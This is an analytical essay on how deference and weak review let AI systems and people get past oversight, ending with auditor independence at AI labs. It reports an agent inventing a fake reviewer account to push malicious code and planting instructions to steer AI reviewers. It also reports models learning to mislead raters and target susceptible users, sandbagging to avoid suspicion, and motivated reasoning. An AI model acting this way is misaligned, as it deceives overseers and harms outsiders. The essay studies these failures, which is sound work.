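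Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what the incident shows. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators have not authorised. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring.

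Mitchell's point explains the malicious code better than it explains the invented reviewer. AISI had asked the agent to attack a simulated network, but not to lie to anyone. Still, deceiving people is a standard part of hacking, so training data about hacking would include examples of it. The model's training data probably included accounts of the XZ attack, so the agent may have been imitating a known method. That would make the incident weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work, where nothing in the task suggests an attack.

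### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a simulation

During the run, the agent described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether this belief explained the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, then let the model continue with simulated websites so that nothing it did could reach a real person.

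Mythos 5 continued or prepared the attack in all 25 replays even with all 16 clarifications added, for example that the agent was on the live internet and that the attack would affect real people. In separate trials that asked it directly about the attack, about four clarifications in the summary were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An overseer therefore can't learn much from asking such an agent whether its plan is acceptable, because the agent may give the right answer and then act differently. An explicit prohibition worked much better than information, but didn't always stop the agent. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

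Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of Anthropic's own replays that began in the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the targets were real.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human developers use such assistants. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, even though most of the new evidence suggested otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks in this way, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training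 needed to test this. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Motivated reasoning makes an agent harder to oversee, because its notes contain an argument that its action is harmless. Anthropic concluded that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason. Such notes could also mislead a human reviewer, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

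Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. The models sometimes invented identities in these attacks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra doing so. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real.

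Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better. Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed, XenoSpectrum reports. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, while most of the newer models mentioned harm or the limits of the task. A model deterred only by obstacles would presumably attack more often where review is weaker.

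AISI planned an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 AISI was still giving METR access to the records, so the detailed findings so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

### What invented reviewers can achieve

False accounts can defeat a review in two ways. If the software counts approvals without checking who gave them, an attacker can use false accounts to supply the required number. If a real person makes the decision, as in both of these cases, the attacker has to use the accounts to change that person's mind.

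For example, suppose a maintainer expects 90% of newcomers' changes to be sound, and a competent independent reviewer approves 90% of sound changes and 30% of bad ones. Each approval then triples the odds that a change is sound. Two approvals raise those odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so the maintainer would expect only one such change in 82 to be bad. But if the change's author controls both reviewing accounts, the approvals provide no information, and the risk is still at least one in ten.

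False approvals can also outweigh a true warning. The same kind of reviewer objects to 70% of bad changes and 10% of sound ones, so one objection multiplies the odds that a change is bad by seven. With no approvals, an objection should raise the maintainer's estimate that the change is bad from 10% to 44%. If the maintainer also believes the two false approvals, the estimate is only 8%. Mythos 5's second account appeared just after the public warning, when it could do the most to counteract it. Unlike the information cascades described earlier, which can begin by chance among honest people, this agreement would have come from a single author.

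The maintainer can avoid this problem by checking a warning instead of counting how many accounts agree with it. Reading the code or running it safely shows whether a change contains malware. Letting any objection block a change would go too far, because an attacker could invent objectors as easily as supporters and use them to hold up good work.

In a company, approvals usually come from employees' own accounts, so inventing a second approver is harder. An agent with email access could still pose as the supplier and email the finance manager to confirm a new bank account number. The manager could guard against this by calling the supplier on a phone number the agent did not provide, such as one from an old contract.

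An agent can also put pressure on a model that replaces the human reviewer. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to insert instructions that would steer the review. A person would probably ignore such text or find it suspicious, but an AI reviewer might obey it. Using both human and AI reviewers would at least force an attacker to succeed with two different methods.

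### How much the failed attempt proves

The July incident is good evidence that an AI agent can try to manufacture agreement among its overseers without anyone suggesting it, but very weak evidence about how often that would work. A method that fools half of all maintainers would still fail on its first attempt half the time, and AISI's later experiments used simulated reviewers.

There is also little sign that the agent had found a weakness specific to this maintainer. It used familiar tricks on someone it had researched briefly. The XZ attackers tailored their pressure more closely, using Collin's own account of his health as a reason for him to give up control. They also had more than two years, during which Tan did useful work and earned trust, while the main sequence in the AISI incident lasted about 35 hours.

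Agents may not always be so short of time. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A false identity can therefore outlast the run that created it, and a series of agents could in principle build the kind of record that made Collin trust Tan.

AISI has since restricted its agents' internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it resumed most of its testing around the start of October (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). These measures protect outsiders from AISI's own tests, but maintainers still have to protect themselves against pressure from other sources.

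Both attacks were discovered because someone with no duty to check the software happened to look closely. Projects can't rely on that kind of luck. They could require a second maintainer to approve every change and release, including those by a trusted colleague, and to compare the published package with the public code. This rule would have made Tan's task harder, but it needs at least two active and independent maintainers. The only XZ Utils maintainer besides Tan was Collin, who was already struggling to answer his email.

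## Models trained on human approval

The agent in the July 2026 test planned its deception, but an AI system could also benefit from its overseers' habits without planning anything. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters often approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the language model will tend to produce more of it, even if it has no information about who the raters are.

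A model could come to exploit reviewers' predictable deference in three ways. Training can favour outputs that reviewers wrongly accept (selection), the model can learn to behave differently toward different reviewers (targeting), or it can reason about whom to persuade and how (strategy). Researchers have tested selection with people, but most of the evidence on targeting and strategy comes from simulated users and automated graders.

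### Selection: wrong answers that reviewers accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human approval. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

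| Task and source of reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on public ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained on human approval, evaluators approved more of its outputs, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort does not explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained, so a second reviewer from the same pool would probably also have been easier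 to mislead.

However, the training behind these results was unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the software and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that it kept only roughly the first tenth of each passage. In about 87% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it.

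Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering set-ups with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

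The human results still show how convincing a model can become when it cannot determine what is true and its reward does not depend on the truth. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but some agents do work in such conditions. For example, a payment agent may have to explain a supplier's new bank account to approvers when neither the agent nor the approvers have any record of why the account changed.

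An April 2025 update to ChatGPT provides better evidence that training on approval can go wrong in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. It began withdrawing the update within days. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

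The launch decision was also a failure of oversight. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, so the company sided with the users. Their approval was weak evidence against the testers' doubts, because the model had been trained partly to win that kind of approval.

Training a critic alongside the model may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that having a second model dispute the first one's solutions reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The judges were AI models, though, and were not easy to persuade of the truth. In one experiment, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

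### Three raters and a senior colleague

Deference among raters can make it much easier for training to reward wrong outputs. Suppose three raters vote on each output and the majority decides whether training rewards it. Each rater has a different weakness, such as trusting precise figures. A rater accepts a wrong output 80% of the time if it fits their weakness and 10% of the time otherwise. The table gives the chance that a wrong output wins the vote.

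| Weaknesses that the output fits | Raters judge independently | Two raters copy the senior rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% |
| The senior rater's only | 15% | 80% |
| The senior rater's and one other | 67% | 80% |
| All three | 90% | 80% |

An output has to fit all three raters' weaknesses to win at least 80% of votes if they judge independently, but only the senior rater's weakness if the others follow the senior rater. One follower is enough, because the senior rater and that follower form a majority.

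Deference among raters also affects how quickly training finds a weakness to exploit. If one wrong output in ten fits any given rater's weakness, and the three raters' weaknesses are unrelated, then one in ten fits the senior rater's weakness but only one in a thousand fits all three. The model would by chance find a reliable way to win approval a hundred times as often with a deferential panel as with an independent one, even without any information that the panel has a senior member.

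Independence among raters slows this process but may not stop it. Each additional weakness that an output exploits raises its chance of approval, so a model could learn to exploit them one at a time during training. A model that had learned to exploit all three would fool the independent panel slightly more often than the deferential one. Neither case accounts for raters improving with experience. Wen and colleagues did not test whether deference among their evaluators would change the outcome.

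Choosing raters who think differently also has a drawback. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. The experts' agreement on how answers handled boundaries was 0.087, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. When agreement is this low, a rating depends more on the rater than on the answer, and a model trained on such ratings may learn the raters' quirks. Hiring only raters who agree with one another makes the ratings more consistent, but those raters may also share more blind spots.

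### Targeting: different behaviour for different people

A model that can tell its reviewers apart can win approval without an output that fools most of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users, who asked for emotional support, travel bookings, political opinions or advice on risky choices.

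In the emotional-support setting, some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, and others did not. The chatbot could see background information that hinted at which kind of user it was talking to. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the model before training, probably because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. An auditor who samples ordinary conversations could miss the behaviour for the same reason.

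Williams and colleagues' remedies worked only partly. Adding conventional safety examples made little difference to the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began discouraging people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

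All the users were simulated and responded as the researchers had instructed. Williams and colleagues also argue that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

That protection is weaker for an agent inside a company. A payment agent may process decisions by the same clerk and manager every day, and have access to their emails and a record of what each has approved. If its developer trained it on those approvals, it could learn that the manager accepts anything the clerk has signed. No published experiment has tested this on real employees.

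*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides newer evidence that training can confine bad behaviour to particular cues. The researchers rewarded an openly available model for answering harmful requests only when the requests came in a certain form. After training, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, but still refused nearly all plainly worded ones. The researchers deliberately chose the cue, which was the form of the request rather than the identity of a reviewer.

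They also tested a defence called character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. Halfway through the harmful training, character-trained models gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the model without character training, but by the end their rate was almost as high. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models wrote out reasons why their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other model. AISI found the same kind of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5.

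### Strategy: reasoning about the reviewer

Models sometimes reason about how their work will be judged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training, before any safety training. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the automated grader rewarded, then put them in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to be honest.

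| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. This is strong evidence that a model can adapt to a judge's preferences, but the judge in this case was software. Safety training might also have weakened the effect in the version OpenAI released.

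Højmark and colleagues found similar signs in other companies' models. Anthropic had reported that one of its Mythos models submitted a deliberately worse answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Avoiding a reviewer's suspicion is closer to the strategy that would threaten human oversight. The agent that invented a second reviewer in July 2026 went further by acting on real people.

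To exploit deference within a panel, a model would also have to work out whom the others follow. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that o3 was poor at a related task, finding out what a target knew and wanted. o3 had to persuade a software target to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. It did very well when it was told what the target knew and wanted. When it had to find out for itself, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well.

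Yet o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders when the targets were people, most clearly when it already had information about what they knew and wanted. A model can therefore be persuasive without being good at working out what someone knows and wants. o3's failure at this offers little lasting reassurance, because newer models may well do better.

### Persuading the public

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. In conversations about political issues, AI shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI increased donations by more than three times as much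 as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from the volume of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human-length messages at human speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

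This is weak evidence about trained reviewers. The participants were paid volunteers giving opinions on contested questions, with no duty to check anything and little to lose if they were wrong, whereas a finance manager can open the invoice or phone the supplier. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, and a company would not normally give its payment agent that instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test that risk.

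Participants who knew more about the issue were slightly better protected. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a fairly large amount about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little. Most of the effect on political views had faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, but in an approval process the persuasion has to last only until the manager clicks "approve". A company could limit the length of an agent's explanations so that approvers have fewer claims to check, but nobody has shown that this would improve their decisions.

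### How a good record reduces checking

An AI system can also benefit from deference simply by being reliable most of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and catches every error, while an error that escapes takes 10 hours to fix. In that case, checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error exceeds 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600).

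A sensible reviewer would therefore check everything from a system that makes errors in 5% of cases and nothing from one that makes them in 4%. More errors would get through with the better system, because nobody would check its output. The expected time per case would still fall from 27 minutes to 24, but this is a bad trade-off if the 600 minutes leave out harm to people outside the company.

Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one. Suppose the agent makes errors in 10% of cases, and the clerk and the manager each expect the other to catch 70% of them. Each then expects errors to remain in only 3% of cases, below the 4.5% at which checking is worth the time, so neither checks and all the errors get through.

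The reviewers' estimate of the error rate may also be too low, because they can count only the errors they catch. In Wen and colleagues' first set of results, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before the model was trained and about 35% afterwards. If the share of errors caught fell by the same amount for a system with a true error rate of 10%, its recorded error rate would fall from 5.9% to 3.5%. That would put it below the 4.5% threshold and give its reviewers a reason to stop checking, even though the system had become no more accurate. Selection and a good record could reinforce each other in this way unless somebody planted known errors or carefully audited a random sample.

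In October 2026 Lijo reported a test of what happens when a reviewer overestimates a system's reliability, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. One model checked 40 short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the original figures. Its instructions gave the costs above, at three minutes per figure. Twelve of the briefs (30%) contained an error.

| What the reviewer learned about the error rate | Briefs it did not check at all | Briefs that still had an error afterwards |
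|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3%, which was false | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | 26 of 40 or more | 7 of 40 |

The warning made little difference. In 26 reviews the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the brief, so its misplaced trust affected how much it checked but not how well it judged what it found. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had seem to have had the opposite problem. They spent as long looking but missed more.

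A model given the costs in its instructions may simply be doing the arithmetic, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about people, who rarely know these numbers. The closest human evidence Lijo discusses is an experiment with management consultants on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with AI took 26 to 31 minutes and were right 60% to 71% of the time. The consultants with AI may have trusted it too much, or they may not have cared enough about an experimental task to check.

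A company can measure a system's reliability before it stops checking, but that takes more evidence than a good first month provides. By Lijo's rule of thumb, about 67 cases in a row must pass a careful audit before the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. The number grows with the stakes. If an undetected error wasted 1,000 hours instead of 10, the error rate would have to be below 0.045%, and the company would need about 6,700 clean audits of the same kind of task, done by the same version of the system.

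## Auditors paid by those they audit

Deference can mislead an overseer who wants to catch mistakes. Other overseers benefit from approving, and a more careful procedure may do little to change what they report. Their reports depend on who chose them, who pays them and what they would lose by objecting.

### Tirole's model of collusion

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. An owner hires a supervisor to watch an agent, which in economics means a person who works for someone else, not software. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the agent wants to keep from the owner, and can hide it but can't forge it. Because honest supervisors often find nothing, the owner can't tell whether a silent one is hiding something. The agent can therefore offer the supervisor a side payment for silence. The supervisor gains by accepting if the payment is worth more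 than the reward for reporting, so the owner can prevent the deal by setting that reward higher than the agent could afford to offer.

Suppose a supplier sends a false invoice for $80,000, and the clerk finds proof that it is false. The clerk would get a $10,000 bonus for reporting it. If the clerk keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that a later check will expose them, which would cost them $200,000 in lost earnings. The lowest payment for which the clerk would stay silent is

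$10,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $50,000

The supplier gains $80,000 if the invoice goes through, so any payment between $50,000 and $80,000 leaves both of them better off.

Suppose the finance manager, who has the same incentives, also checks for fraud. If both find the proof, silencing them costs $100,000, more than the fraud is worth. The supplier could instead pay only the clerk and hope that the manager misses the fraud. The table shows what this would bring in if the manager misses 30% of frauds when checking independently. It ignores any penalty for the supplier if the manager objects.

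| How the manager reviews | Chance that the fraud passes | Supplier's expected gain, for a $50,000 payment to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every invoice independently | 30% | $24,000 |
| Copies the clerk on half of the invoices | 65% | $52,000 |
| Always copies the clerk | 100% | $80,000 |

A manager who always follows the clerk does not increase the bribe the supplier must pay for silence. The manager may be honest and willing to report any fraud they find, but the supplier can ignore them. Even a manager who copies the clerk only half the time leaves the bribe slightly profitable.

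More frequent later checks could protect the company without a second approver. If they raised the chance of exposure from 20% to above 35%, silencing the clerk alone would cost the supplier more than $80,000, provided the supplier could not also bribe whoever made the later checks.

The model probably overstates how easily people collude, because many would refuse any bribe and neither side can enforce the deal in court. But people can also collude without a bribe. Two engineers can approve each other's changes without reading them, as the missile officers at Malmstrom protected one another's careers by sharing test answers. An auditor may expect a lenient report to bring more work. If a client brings in $15,000 a year in profit and would otherwise stay for four years, an honest report that loses the client costs the auditor $60,000. In the example above, that would be enough to buy the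 auditor's silence, and the client would pay it through ordinary invoices. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company under review has a similar reason to be lenient. Nobody has to say anything in these cases, so the collusion is very hard to prove.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants choose and pay the auditors. The rules seemed strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

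Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year test of a different system, which they ran with the state regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups.

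| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks that could affect the auditor | Very few | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

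Staff from independent engineering colleges did the rechecks, visiting without warning, typically ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The researchers also rechecked some plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors, to measure how often those auditors reported falsely.

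About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions from plants under the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system than at plants that had hired it directly. Evidently the firms knew how to measure pollution, and how honestly they reported it depended on which system they worked under. Replacing bad auditors with more skilled ones, without changing the system, might have achieved very little.

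Higher pay is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The reformed system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but travelling to the plant, taking samples and analysing them cost about 26,000. So an auditor who had previously measured nothing earned slightly less, on average, by starting to do the work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. With rechecks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would decide whether to rehire them, and if only auditors' pay rose, plants could still offer side payments. Random assignment removes the plant's control over future contracts, and rechecks raise the risk of exposure, which accounted for most of the price of silence in the invoice example.

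The experiment measured false reports rather than agreements to make them. Some auditors may have saved money by not taking samples, and guessed that a reading just below the limit would please everyone. The experiment also dealt with quantities that a second team could measure again ten days later, whereas an auditor who judges whether an AI company has its risks under control rarely has such a number.

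### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Outside reviewers of AI companies usually work by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

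The best-documented case is the work of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work ran from August to October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

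METR's finances look quite different from those of a Gujarat auditor. METR is funded by donations, and takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models.

Access probably matters more to METR than tokens. METR can assess a company's private data only if the company lets it in, and Anthropic can stop doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) notes that METR's staff will know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". In Tirole's terms, Anthropic doesn't need to offer a side payment, because it can already end METR's access if METR offends it.

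When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic also had some influence over the text of the summary. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

### METR's reviews of November 2026

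The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster.

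METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see how much is missing, but they still have to put a lot of trust in METR's judgment. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

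On the same day, METR criticised part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

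The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference. The public learned of it in November, long after the company had relied on its own reading.

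### Is there evidence of collusion?

There is plenty of evidence that METR depends on Anthropic. SE Gyges also points to personal ties, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges suspects an indirect funding link to Anthropic's investors as well, but admits this is impossible to prove. These facts give METR reasons to be lenient, but they do not show that it has hidden or softened a finding in return for anything.

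METR has, however, criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still let METR begin its most intensive review that August, so METR did not lose its access by criticizing the company openly.

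This is reasonable evidence that METR isn't simply trading silence for access, but outsiders see only the criticism that METR publishes. A lenient evaluator could criticise the company's wording to appear credible and leave out something worse. Duflo and colleagues could count false reports in Gujarat because another team had measured the same chimneys and drains. No second team has published an assessment based on the private evidence that METR saw, so nobody can say whether or how often METR errs in Anthropic's favour.

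An evaluator can also become biased without any deal. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. METR's staff learn far more by working inside Anthropic than they could from outside, but they may also come to share the company's assumptions about which risks are serious. Publishing METR's reasoning would help reveal this kind of bias, which a search for secret payments would miss.

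### Why developers control access

Developers give three main reasons for limiting what outsiders see and publish. The first is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Keeping information from competitors can also serve safety, since publishing a method for faster AI research might speed up the whole industry. Secrecy justifies withholding information from the public, but not from everybody. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report while outsiders read a redacted one. A regulator with the full text could judge whether a redaction protects a secret or only spares the company embarrassment.

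In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, while accepting that some redactions are unavoidable. Cotra argues that this lets outside scientists judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, although METR said so openly.

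Security is the second reason, because every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through part of a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses. It restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames for them (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Working on company premises reduces the risk of leaks, but also makes it easier for the company to shut the evaluator out.

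The third reason is that few people are qualified to do the work. SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Brundage and colleagues also list the supply of auditors among the most urgent problems. A shortage limits the number of audits, but it doesn't mean the developer should choose the auditor. The researchers in Gujarat also drew auditors at random from a modest pool, with 42 firms active in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three AI evaluators were qualified, a random draw would fairly often give a developer the same one again, but the developer still couldn't promise it the next contract.

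### Changing who appoints the auditor

A company can get around the secrecy problem by using employees as auditors. Internal auditors examine the company's controls and report directly to its board instead of to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that in-house teams expose less sensitive information than outside firms but raise more doubts about independence. The paper describes advantages of a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. Such a team could have compared the private and public versions of the August report before Anthropic published it. But the company would still pay the team's salaries, and a board preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic's was in late 2026, may also prefer favorable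 findings.

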